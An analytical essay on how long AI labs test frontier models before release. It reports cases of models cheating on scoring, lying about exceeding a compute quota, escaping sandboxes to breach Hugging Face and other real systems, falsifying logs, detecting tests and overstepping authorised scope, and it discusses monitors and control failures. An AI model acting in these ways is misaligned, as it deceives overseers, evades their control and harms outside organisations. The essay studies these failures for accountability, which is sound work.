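According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a summary of a TechCrunch story, METR wrote that it evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time". It had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and it expected a higher score with more effort. A test that underrates a model's abilities can make the model seem safer than it is. In its own summary of METR's work, OpenAI reported that the testing took 15 days but left out METR's complaint. It did include METR's broader warning that tests on a fully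 trained model allow only "limited safety assurances".

In those 15 days METR still caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its task attempts. In an exercise on making a computation run faster, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer. Apollo Research caught it lying about its own conduct. In one scenario the model raised its computing quota from 100 credits to 500 against instructions, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the limit. Short testing can reveal such behaviour, but it is much less useful for finding out how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use.

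The complaints in 2026 concerned Anthropic, which released a system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February (Anthropic, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quoted the card's statement that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined an early snapshot "over 3 working days". Mowshowitz thought this was enough time only for limited automated tests. The institute still found, among other things, that the model was much less likely than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, to sabotage safety research. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, also tested the model, but Mowshowitz found no results from those tests in the card.

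Apollo Research did not reach a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model remarked on being tested so often that, according to Mowshowitz, Apollo needed more time than it had. To find out whether such a model behaves well only in tests, an evaluator has to build more realistic ones, which according to Charnock and colleagues can rarely be done in three weeks. The time needed for a proper evaluation may therefore be growing as models improve, even if the time available stays the same.

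In a companion post, Mowshowitz wrote that he used to criticise OpenAI for short evaluation periods, but that Anthropic now also released models every month or two and gave outside testers "only days". Mowshowitz is an opinionated commentator, but the figure of three working days comes from Anthropic. This is some of the best evidence that short testing windows are common beyond OpenAI, which the insider accounts could not show.

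Evaluators also have reasons to hold back criticism. METR depends on developers for early access, and OpenAI reviews its reports before publication. METR wrote that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report did not change the conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. It also wrote that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An evaluator's complaint about time therefore deserves a lot of weight, but the lack of a complaint is only weak evidence that the evaluator had enough time.

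METR now publishes fewer dated evaluation reports, which leaves less evidence for comparing one model's testing window with another's. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 11 reports published between August 2024 and August 2025, eight of them in partnership with the developer, and three in the following 13 months. It lists none for GPT-6 Astra. METR does not appear to have done less work, since it also ran two rounds of broader risk assessments in 2026. These may be more useful than another test of a finished model, which in METR's view cannot show whether the model has learned to evade monitoring.

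### Google's late report, and others

METR's list also includes no Google models, so it has no dated log for Google like the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The complaints about Google in 2025 concerned its documentation.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it experimental, and published a first model card about three weeks later. Critics said this broke the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and 15 other companies had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and to be open with the public about how they did so. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the commitments. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through safety checks,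 including some by outside testers.

This episode is evidence that Google published late, but not that it shortened its testing, because a company can test a model thoroughly and then take three weeks to write up the results. During those three weeks, the public was using the model and could not check what Google had tested. The critics also fairly pointed out that the word "experimental" does little to reduce the risk once anyone can use the model. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro differs from o3, where people who tested the model said they had too little time.

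Other missing or late reports are also weak evidence that a company cut its testing, though a company that had done so would have a motive to withhold or delay them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. Two months earlier it had said GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model either, but it published a long system card for that model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in August. These gaps make it harder to find out how long the companies tested their models.

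### Whether the windows have shrunk

If GPT-4's testers really had six months, testing windows shrank steeply between 2023 and 2025. The documents show no further fall after that. METR had 7 days for GPT-4.5, 15 days for o3 and o4-mini together, and 15 days for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The Financial Times published its story about shrinking windows in the same month that METR finished testing o3 and o4-mini, a window twice as long as its previous one with OpenAI. But METR had to split that time between two models, which left about a week for each, so the series looks roughly flat. Three figures from one evaluator about one company can't show much more than that. The UK institute's three days are the shortest window in the table, but they come from a different evaluator and a different developer.

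The same number of days may also allow less testing than it used to. On METR's measure of task length, GPT-4.5 reached about 30 minutes, o3 about an hour and a half, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about two hours and 40 minutes. METR therefore had 14 days of access per hour of task length for GPT-4.5, 10 for o3, and between 5 and 6 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This measure is crude, partly because METR changed its set of tasks during this period, but longer tasks take longer to design and run, and more work to score. METR has very few tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours, and it had to score two of them by hand for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

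### Automated tests as an explanation

OpenAI mainly defends short testing windows by saying that automated tests run faster, and its documents partly support this. It ran automated preparedness tests on GPT-4.5 throughout training and on early checkpoints, then ran a final set on the launched model. With this approach, a company has done most of its testing by the time training ends, so a short gap between the end of training and release is less alarming than it looks.

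Automation can also replace slower human red teaming, but it may miss some weaknesses. To test GPT-4.5's resistance to harmful requests, OpenAI reused attacks that people had devised against earlier models instead of commissioning new human red teaming, because the old attacks still succeeded often enough to be informative. On a set built from attacks on o3-mini, GPT-4.5 gave safe answers to 51% of the prompts, o1 to 63% and o3-mini to only 26%. OpenAI attributed o3-mini's low score to the fact that people had devised these attacks against that model alone. By the same reasoning, people who spent a few weeks attacking GPT-4.5 might have found weaknesses that the old prompts missed. On a second set, built for OpenAI's deep research tool, that tool did about as well as o1, so old attacks may understate a new model's weaknesses only in some cases.

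People still have to interpret the results of automated tests. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an AI monitor checked 385 runs and flagged 27 as possible cheating. METR's staff read those 27 and judged that 14 were real. Counting the 14 as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 50 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The monitor spared the staff from reading the other 358 runs, but about half of its flags were wrong. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could identify the cheating but could not decide which of its three very different estimates to believe.

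Anthropic reported a different limit with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Mowshowitz, the model did so well on most of the automated tests of whether it could do a researcher's work that they no longer helped Anthropic rule out that danger. Running them more times would not have changed that. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Five first gave answers suggesting that the model could already replace a junior researcher, or could within three months. Anthropic went back to all five and found that each had either meant something else or, on reflection, had a lower opinion of the model, so in the final count none of the 16 thought it could. The five may have misread the question, but the result would be more reassuring if Anthropic had questioned the other 11 as closely.

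Under time pressure, Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. As Peter Wildeford pointed out in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could interfere with its own evaluation this way. Nobody reported that the model did so. But automation justifies shorter testing windows only if the automated tests are sound, and the shortage of time left people less opportunity to check that they were.

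### Small updates as an explanation

The other innocent explanation is that a model needs less testing if it is only slightly better than one already tested. Anthropic (2026) relied on this reasoning in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, concluding that the model did not go beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. This is a sensible way to save time if Anthropic tested Mythos Preview thoroughly, but any gaps in that testing would also affect the assessment of Opus 4.8.

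METR made the argument more carefully for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After evaluating GPT-5, it had concluded that further improvements no bigger than the step from o3 to GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous, so it only had to show that the new model fell within that limit.

The weakness of this approach is that small steps add up. METR estimated the length of task a model can handle at about 90 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of roughly 1.5. Four steps of that size would multiply the length by more than five, though each alone would count as small. METR said it would in future define its limits by time or computing power, though its reason was that it thought a limit stated in terms of capability made the argument circular. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead, with a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Its June 2026 estimates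 for GPT-5.6 Sol fell on both sides of that figure, depending on how it treated the model's cheating, so it is unclear whether the projection held up.

The argument also depends on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions from METR, and METR did not independently verify those answers. The questions included whether training had given the model any reason to hide its reasoning and whether OpenAI knew of evidence that contradicted METR's results. METR said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to the first such checklist, for GPT-5, had increased its confidence in its results, and that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

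The small-update explanation fits GPT-4o well, because METR later found no significant gain over GPT-4. It does not fit o3, which METR found to be more capable than any other public model and to have improved faster than past trends predicted. That made o3 the kind of model that most needed long testing. Automated tests may have made up for some of the lost time, but METR thought it had not found the limits of what o3 could do. Among releases with recorded testing times, both innocent explanations, a small update and automated testing, are weakest for o3, which also drew the most complaints from insiders.

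## Incidents after short testing, and whether time was the cause

Short testing caused an incident only if longer testing would have prevented it. This can't be tested directly, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of several failures, including who noticed what and when. The best known are an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 and a series of cases in 2026 in which models under test broke into the computers of real organisations. To judge whether time was the cause, it helps to ask whether each failure would still have happened if the developer had a few more weeks but the same staff, tests and rules.

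### The flattering update

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, which researchers call sycophancy, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company named mental health and emotional over-reliance as concerns but gave no count of people harmed.

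OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle". The incident also weakens the argument for testing small updates lightly, because changes can interact in ways that testing them separately doesn't reveal.

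The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before launch. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But some of the in-house experts who talk to each new model before release felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. With only the experts' concerns as a reason to hold back the update, OpenAI released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

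Two more weeks of the same tests would probably have changed nothing. A longer A/B test would have collected more votes from people who enjoyed the flattery and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The experts had already noticed a problem, and the company's rules made it easy to overrule them. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress. Extra weeks would have helped if OpenAI had spent them building a test for sycophancy, but its launch process did not require one.

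The best argument for more time is that two days of full release made the problem obvious. A trial with volunteers, which OpenAI said it might add before some later launches, could have drawn the same complaints from far fewer people. It would lengthen testing a little, but its value would come from asking users what they thought of the model's behaviour, which the A/B test had not done well.

Hurry may have played some part, because OpenAI did not say how long it had tested the update, and a company may find it easier to admit one misjudgement than a habit of rushing. But OpenAI's account is unflattering in other ways, and its decision to trust the ratings over the experts is enough to explain the launch. OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block future launches even when the numbers looked good.

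### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. The models ran as agents, working through tasks on their own over many steps. Each agent had its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and the other agents. The agents found ways to reach the internet and one another, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own.

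This had started well before July. Agents had been leaving one another messages on a shared internal service since May, and the technical report that OpenAI published in August lists several occasions when staff saw signs of trouble:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What happened next | Distance from July 11, when the main breach began |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board | About 46 days before |
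| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop | 14 days before |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the known holes and resumed cyber tests on July 7 | 6 days before |
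| July 19 | A tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym tests | 8 days after |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasised that OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20, about a week after the breach.

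The June responders knew that agents were using a message board, but this was unknown to the leaders in charge a week later. OpenAI had the information and about six weeks to use it, so the length of the testing does not explain why the leaders didn't know.

OpenAI published two accounts on the same day. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes the slightly stronger admission that they "should have". The company also said that its present chain-of-thought monitoring, software that checks a model's written reasoning for misconduct, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This claim may be a little generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident using what it had learned. But in July it was already using such monitoring on many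 training runs and on most internal coding work, and had not extended it to these tests.

More testing of the same kind would probably have made things worse. OpenAI found that the longer an agent was allowed to work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. The hardest tasks were the main source of trouble. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Critics of short testing want evaluators to give models more attempts and more effort. OpenAI did that here, and gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get, but the sandbox could not hold the agents.

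A release date also can't explain most of the activity, because the agents behind the breach ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. A rule that gave testers 20 working days before every release would not have covered the research model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* described a similar gap in European law, where the duty to report serious incidents begins once a developer puts a model on the market.

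### Whether hurry played a part

The evidence that hurry was the cause is mostly what OpenAI did after the warnings, along with the executives' reply, months earlier, to the two employees who had emailed them about monitoring. California's lawsuit, filed in November 2026, makes a broader accusation. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem found at every major AI lab, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

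The restart of testing on July 7 is the entry in OpenAI's own timeline that most suggests haste. Two days earlier, the company had learned that an intruder controlled part of its research infrastructure, and responders had linked similar activity to its own tests in June. OpenAI did not explain why it resumed so soon. A company in less of a hurry might have waited until it understood what had happened.

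But a pause alone would only have postponed the breach. The agents escaped again on July 8 through a different, previously unknown flaw, so closing the known holes was not enough. They had also learned some of these habits earlier, in training. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their environment instead of doing the task as intended, and that such probing became more common over one of the training runs. A two-week pause would have prevented the breach only if OpenAI had used it to connect the May and June warnings, add monitoring or rebuild the sandbox. Hurry may well explain why it did none of those things in time, but careless handling of alerts would explain it too.

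The outside review can't settle whether time was the cause. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. But the review's terms, agreed with OpenAI, excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its response. The account of missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which reported them despite having reason to play them down.

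METR's experience shows that extra days are valuable when reviewers also get more to work with. OpenAI first planned for METR's reviewers to stay two days, but they came back twice, once to resolve questions about the data and once because they had noted in their second draft that it was incomplete. OpenAI gave them more to work with each time, which METR said greatly strengthened its report.

### Breaches by other developers' models

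OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest was in April. In one case the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another it published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers.

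Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments, not because they had escaped. While looking for the practice target, they found real ones. Anthropic concluded that this was closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values.

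Neither company noticed the intrusions during about three months of testing. Anthropic's staff began reading the records on July 23, stopped all cyber tests that day and had found all three incidents by July 24. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic's numbers give a rough idea of how much harm extra testing would have done to outsiders. Six breaching runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If that rate held, a developer that ran 20,000 such tests would expect 0.85 breaching runs, and one that ran 40,000 would expect 1.7. Four of the six runs came from the same exercise, so the rate depends heavily on which exercises a developer picks. But when containment has a flaw, doubling the tests doubles the expected damage, so a developer that looks more careful because it tests more can be expected to do more harm.

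In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing, according to Axios. The problem seems to be common. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of further incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, and that it wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones. Since the developers differ in how fast they release models, hurry at one company is unlikely to explain all the incidents. The whole industry may still have moved too fast for its security to keep up, which the length of any single testing period would not show.

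### Models that recognise a test

Extra testing days are also less useful if the model detects that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 often seemed to when Apollo Research examined it. The 2026 breaches add evidence about how models behave when they conclude they are being tested, including when they are wrong.

OpenAI's agents spent much of their effort reasoning about how ExploitGym would score them, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but they had concluded from the public description of the exercises that the scorer would also check whether they had found it honestly. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. METR found successful attempts in about 7% of the records it examined, though all were small trials and easy to spot. Agents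 rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the automated scorer.

Claude Mythos 5, one of the three Anthropic models involved, made the opposite mistake. It noticed that its plan would be a real attack if the internet it saw was real, but decided the environment was staged, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its targets were real and carried on, while the newest of the three, an internal model, stopped when it realised this. Anthropic warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, though they are consistent with newer models behaving better.

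A short calculation shows why a model's ability to recognise tests matters for testing time. Let *q* be the rate at which the model misbehaves in ordinary use, *t* the rate when it believes it is in a test, and *r* the share of tests that it recognises. Testers will measure a rate of *rt* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but in only 0.1% of the tests it recognises, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will then measure 0.48%.

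After 1,000 test runs, testers will have seen about five cases and will know that their estimate is rough. After 10,000, they will have seen about 48 and will feel fairly sure of a rate that is a quarter of the real one. The extra runs make them more confident but bring them no closer to the real rate. More days would help only if testers used them to build more realistic tests, which would lower *r*.

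A model can also misbehave more when it thinks it is being tested, as Mythos 5 did, and the same formula then overstates the danger in ordinary use. The breaches are a handful of cases and don't measure how quickly models are getting better at recognising tests. The evidence also comes mostly from models' written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

### What the failures mean for testing time as a measure

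The GPT-4o update was mainly a failure of judgement. So was the decision to let the June ExploitGym test continue, although pressure to keep the tests moving may have influenced it. In such cases the length of testing is weak evidence of a developer's caution. It matters more whether a worried expert or an on-call engineer can stop a release or a test, and whether anyone above them learns of the problem.

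Anthropic's breaches and the weakness of OpenAI's sandbox were both security failures. In such cases, the length of testing can be a misleading measure of caution, because longer testing may expose outsiders to more risk and a cautious decision may shorten testing. When Anthropic stopped its cyber tests in July, any model then in testing lost days of evaluation unless its release was also delayed. A count of testing days would have made the company look less cautious even though it had become more careful.

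The restart on July 7 and the executives' answer to their staff are the strongest signs of hurry, but the evidence is circumstantial. None of these incidents closely resembles what the o3 testers feared, that a member of the public would get dangerous help. The incidents should therefore barely change *c*, the probability that developers gave up real testing for speed. The breaches would have been about as likely, or more likely, with a testing window twice as long.

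The time between a warning and a halt is a better measure of caution in these cases. After the June 27 alert, ExploitGym agents kept using the compromised service until OpenAI took it offline eight days later. After the July 19 alert, OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day. In August it set a rule that staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

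IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI detected another escape within minutes on September 20, but the training run continued for two hours before people stepped in. If that is right, OpenAI's response got much faster over the summer but still missed the company's own target, assuming the alert counted as severe. The complaint also says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control and had made 27 of them public. Outsiders can tell how long OpenAI took to respond in only a few of those cases, and they know about the June delay because the breach that followed made OpenAI publish it.

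## Releases that were delayed, restricted or cancelled

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back models they could have sold and stopped some of their own training and testing, sometimes for weeks. These decisions suggest that competition does not simply make testing ever shorter. But some are much better evidence against the reports of haste than others, because most of the pauses affected work inside the companies and only three of the decisions clearly delayed a launch.

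### Anthropic's restraint in the spring

In April, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but did not put the model on general sale. It had never before published a system card for a model it was not selling. Anthropic said it made this decision because of the model's large increase in capabilities. The main worry was hacking. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software.

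Anthropic instead gave the model to a consortium, Project Glasswing, whose members used it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. According to a timeline on mythos.one, a website that tracks the model, the consortium had 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. The timeline dates the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to June 9, so ordinary customers waited about two months for a comparable model. The website describes both as public, but according to a later account from Anthropic, customers use Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking, and partners use Mythos 5, which doesn't. Anthropic therefore kept the riskier model restricted after June 9.

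Anthropic did not say what the restriction cost it. The company gave up two months of general sales, but its staff had been using an early version of the model since February 24, according to hugobowne's summary, *Claude Mythos Preview*. Withholding a model from customers reduces a developer's revenue without slowing its research much.

Anthropic also slowed its research that spring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it published in August, describes a freeze of roughly a month, starting in April, on changes to its reinforcement learning environments. These are the tasks a model practises on, earning rewards for success. The company was producing them faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, staff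 found problems in more than 10% of the environments and restored those only after fixing them. In the same period Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

Anthropic published this account a month after admitting that its models had broken into real systems, when it had good reason to show that it had acted early. Outsiders can't check the dates in the account, but it also includes embarrassing admissions, such as that human reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments.

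### The summer pauses

OpenAI had also suspended use of a model before the Hugging Face breach became its main concern. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes how the company gave a few employees a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

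After the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research computing clusters, then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, at most 39 days after it learned of its agents' part in the breach. Other research and work on customer products continued (Fortune, 2026).

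The delay to Astra had a different cause. OpenAI's internal tests over a few days showed a jump in hacking ability, and on the night of August 6 the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The test results slowed the release, which is how a safety framework is supposed to work.

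The pause was narrower than the framework seemed to require. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*), but it let work on Astra continue wherever that work met the new controls. This was defensible because the company had not yet confirmed the rating. However, several experts had told Nolan in July that the models behind the Hugging Face attack already appeared to be Critical, and OpenAI did not answer her questions about that. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the framework's wording left room for dispute.

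Such promises are also easy to change. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but it dropped its unconditional pledge in February 2026.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, judged its new safeguards sufficient and launched Astra that month, but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The company said only that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "several weeks". Outsiders cannot measure the delay because OpenAI had never announced a launch date.

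OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research from the work it did during the pause, without giving a sum. It estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run. The monitoring will continue to use this computing power after the pause ends.

OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests on a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and because they compare two different models, they don't show how much the delay contributed.

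Anthropic's summer pauses began on July 23, when it halted its cyber tests. It restarted internal tests fairly soon and had resumed outside evaluations by August 31, so the suspension of outside evaluations lasted at most 39 days. Reuters reported that it lasted "several weeks", but Anthropic used that phrase in its own post to describe a separate pause in its riskier training environments.

Before restarting, Anthropic built software that blocks an escape attempt before the model's command runs. It also asked outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to check that each exercise can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. A few high-risk training environments were still closed at the end of August.

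### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot from an environment meant to be offline. OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that both resumed on October 1.

During those 11 days OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for ways out, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that was still connected to the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, a Bloomberg story, reported that the company fixed these weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it trusts its safeguards. The company announced the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened,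 so outsiders could easily have thought until then that training was still paused.

On September 28, during this pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. A different model had caused the September 20 incident. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

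OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that is very careful about permission may give up when it meets an obstacle, while a persistent one may go further than the user allowed. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted Jain as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, but Mother Jones, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken.

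Of these cases, this is the clearest evidence that release dates can move. OpenAI had planned the launch for a particular month, but its tests found a fault and the launch did not happen. The fault was in how well the model stayed within its scope. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it did this well, so a successor that did worse would have been awkward to sell.

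In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, academics welcomed the decision, though Fazl Barez of Oxford argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's pointed out that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without the test scores, outsiders can't tell how high the company's threshold was.

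OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. If the original version would have launched in October, customers got an improved one 17 to 47 days late.

### What made restraint possible

These decisions might all have the same explanation, and their dates rule out some of the possible ones. The table compares what had already happened or was publicly known when each decision began.

| Decision, 2026 | Harm by AI models already public | Lawsuit or official pressure | Rival publicly slowing | Hacking or escape involved |
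|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview restricted, April | No | None reported | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's environment freeze, April | No | None reported | No | No |
| Anthropic's test and training pauses, from July 23 | Yes, by OpenAI's | None reported | Not at first | Yes |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, after July 20 | Yes | Florida's lawsuit | Not at first | Yes |
| Astra work restricted, August 7 | Yes | Florida's lawsuit, bill in Congress | Anthropic's cyber tests only | Yes |
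| OpenAI's training pause, September 20 | Yes | Florida's lawsuit | Anthropic had mostly resumed | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled, September 28 | Yes | Florida's lawsuit, Australia's complaint | Calls to slow down | No |

Anthropic acted twice in April without a public incident, so one was not necessary. OpenAI may still have needed one, since all four of its decisions in the table came after the breach.

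Legal exposure is the explanation that best fits OpenAI's decisions in September, because releasing a model known to exceed its permissions would have been hard to defend in court. Florida had sued the company in June and then asked a court to stop it developing new models without further safeguards. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, the company also apologised that week for its models' unauthorised access to four Australian government websites. The access happened in June, but OpenAI did not tell Australia until September, when it emailed a public mailbox.

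Pressure from Washington was less consistent. Rep. Lieu's office was promoting an AI Kill Switch Act in August, but President Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails. OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra, and nothing in the reporting suggests the White House had asked for the delay.

The developers' pauses overlapped in late July and August, but they were probably not responses to each other's restraint. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal a training pause. Anthropic did so two weeks after OpenAI, when most of its own training had already resumed. OpenAI began its September pause alone. Both companies' chief executives supported slowing the industry down, and Anthropic asked for a verifiable way to coordinate a slowdown, which suggests that it did not think one existed.

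Every developer in the table had a strong product on sale when it held back a release. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 two months before it restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra weeks before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But leading developers nearly always have a recent model on sale, and OpenAI had several in April 2025, when o3's testers complained that they had only days to test it. Having a strong product may make it easier for a developer to wait, but it clearly doesn't guarantee that the developer will.

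Hacking ability distinguishes the cases better. A developer that sells a powerful hacking tool to everyone puts its own customers' systems at risk, and the damage can become public within days. If it restricts access, it can still sell or lend the model to large companies that want to defend themselves, so it loses less by being cautious than it would with a model for writing or office work. This explains why Anthropic and OpenAI restricted Mythos Preview and Astra, but not why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were in honesty and obedience, and two months of public breaches had made those faults much more embarrassing.

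### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic could argue that these cases show damage control. Most of the pauses followed harm, most were short, and OpenAI kept launching other models during them.

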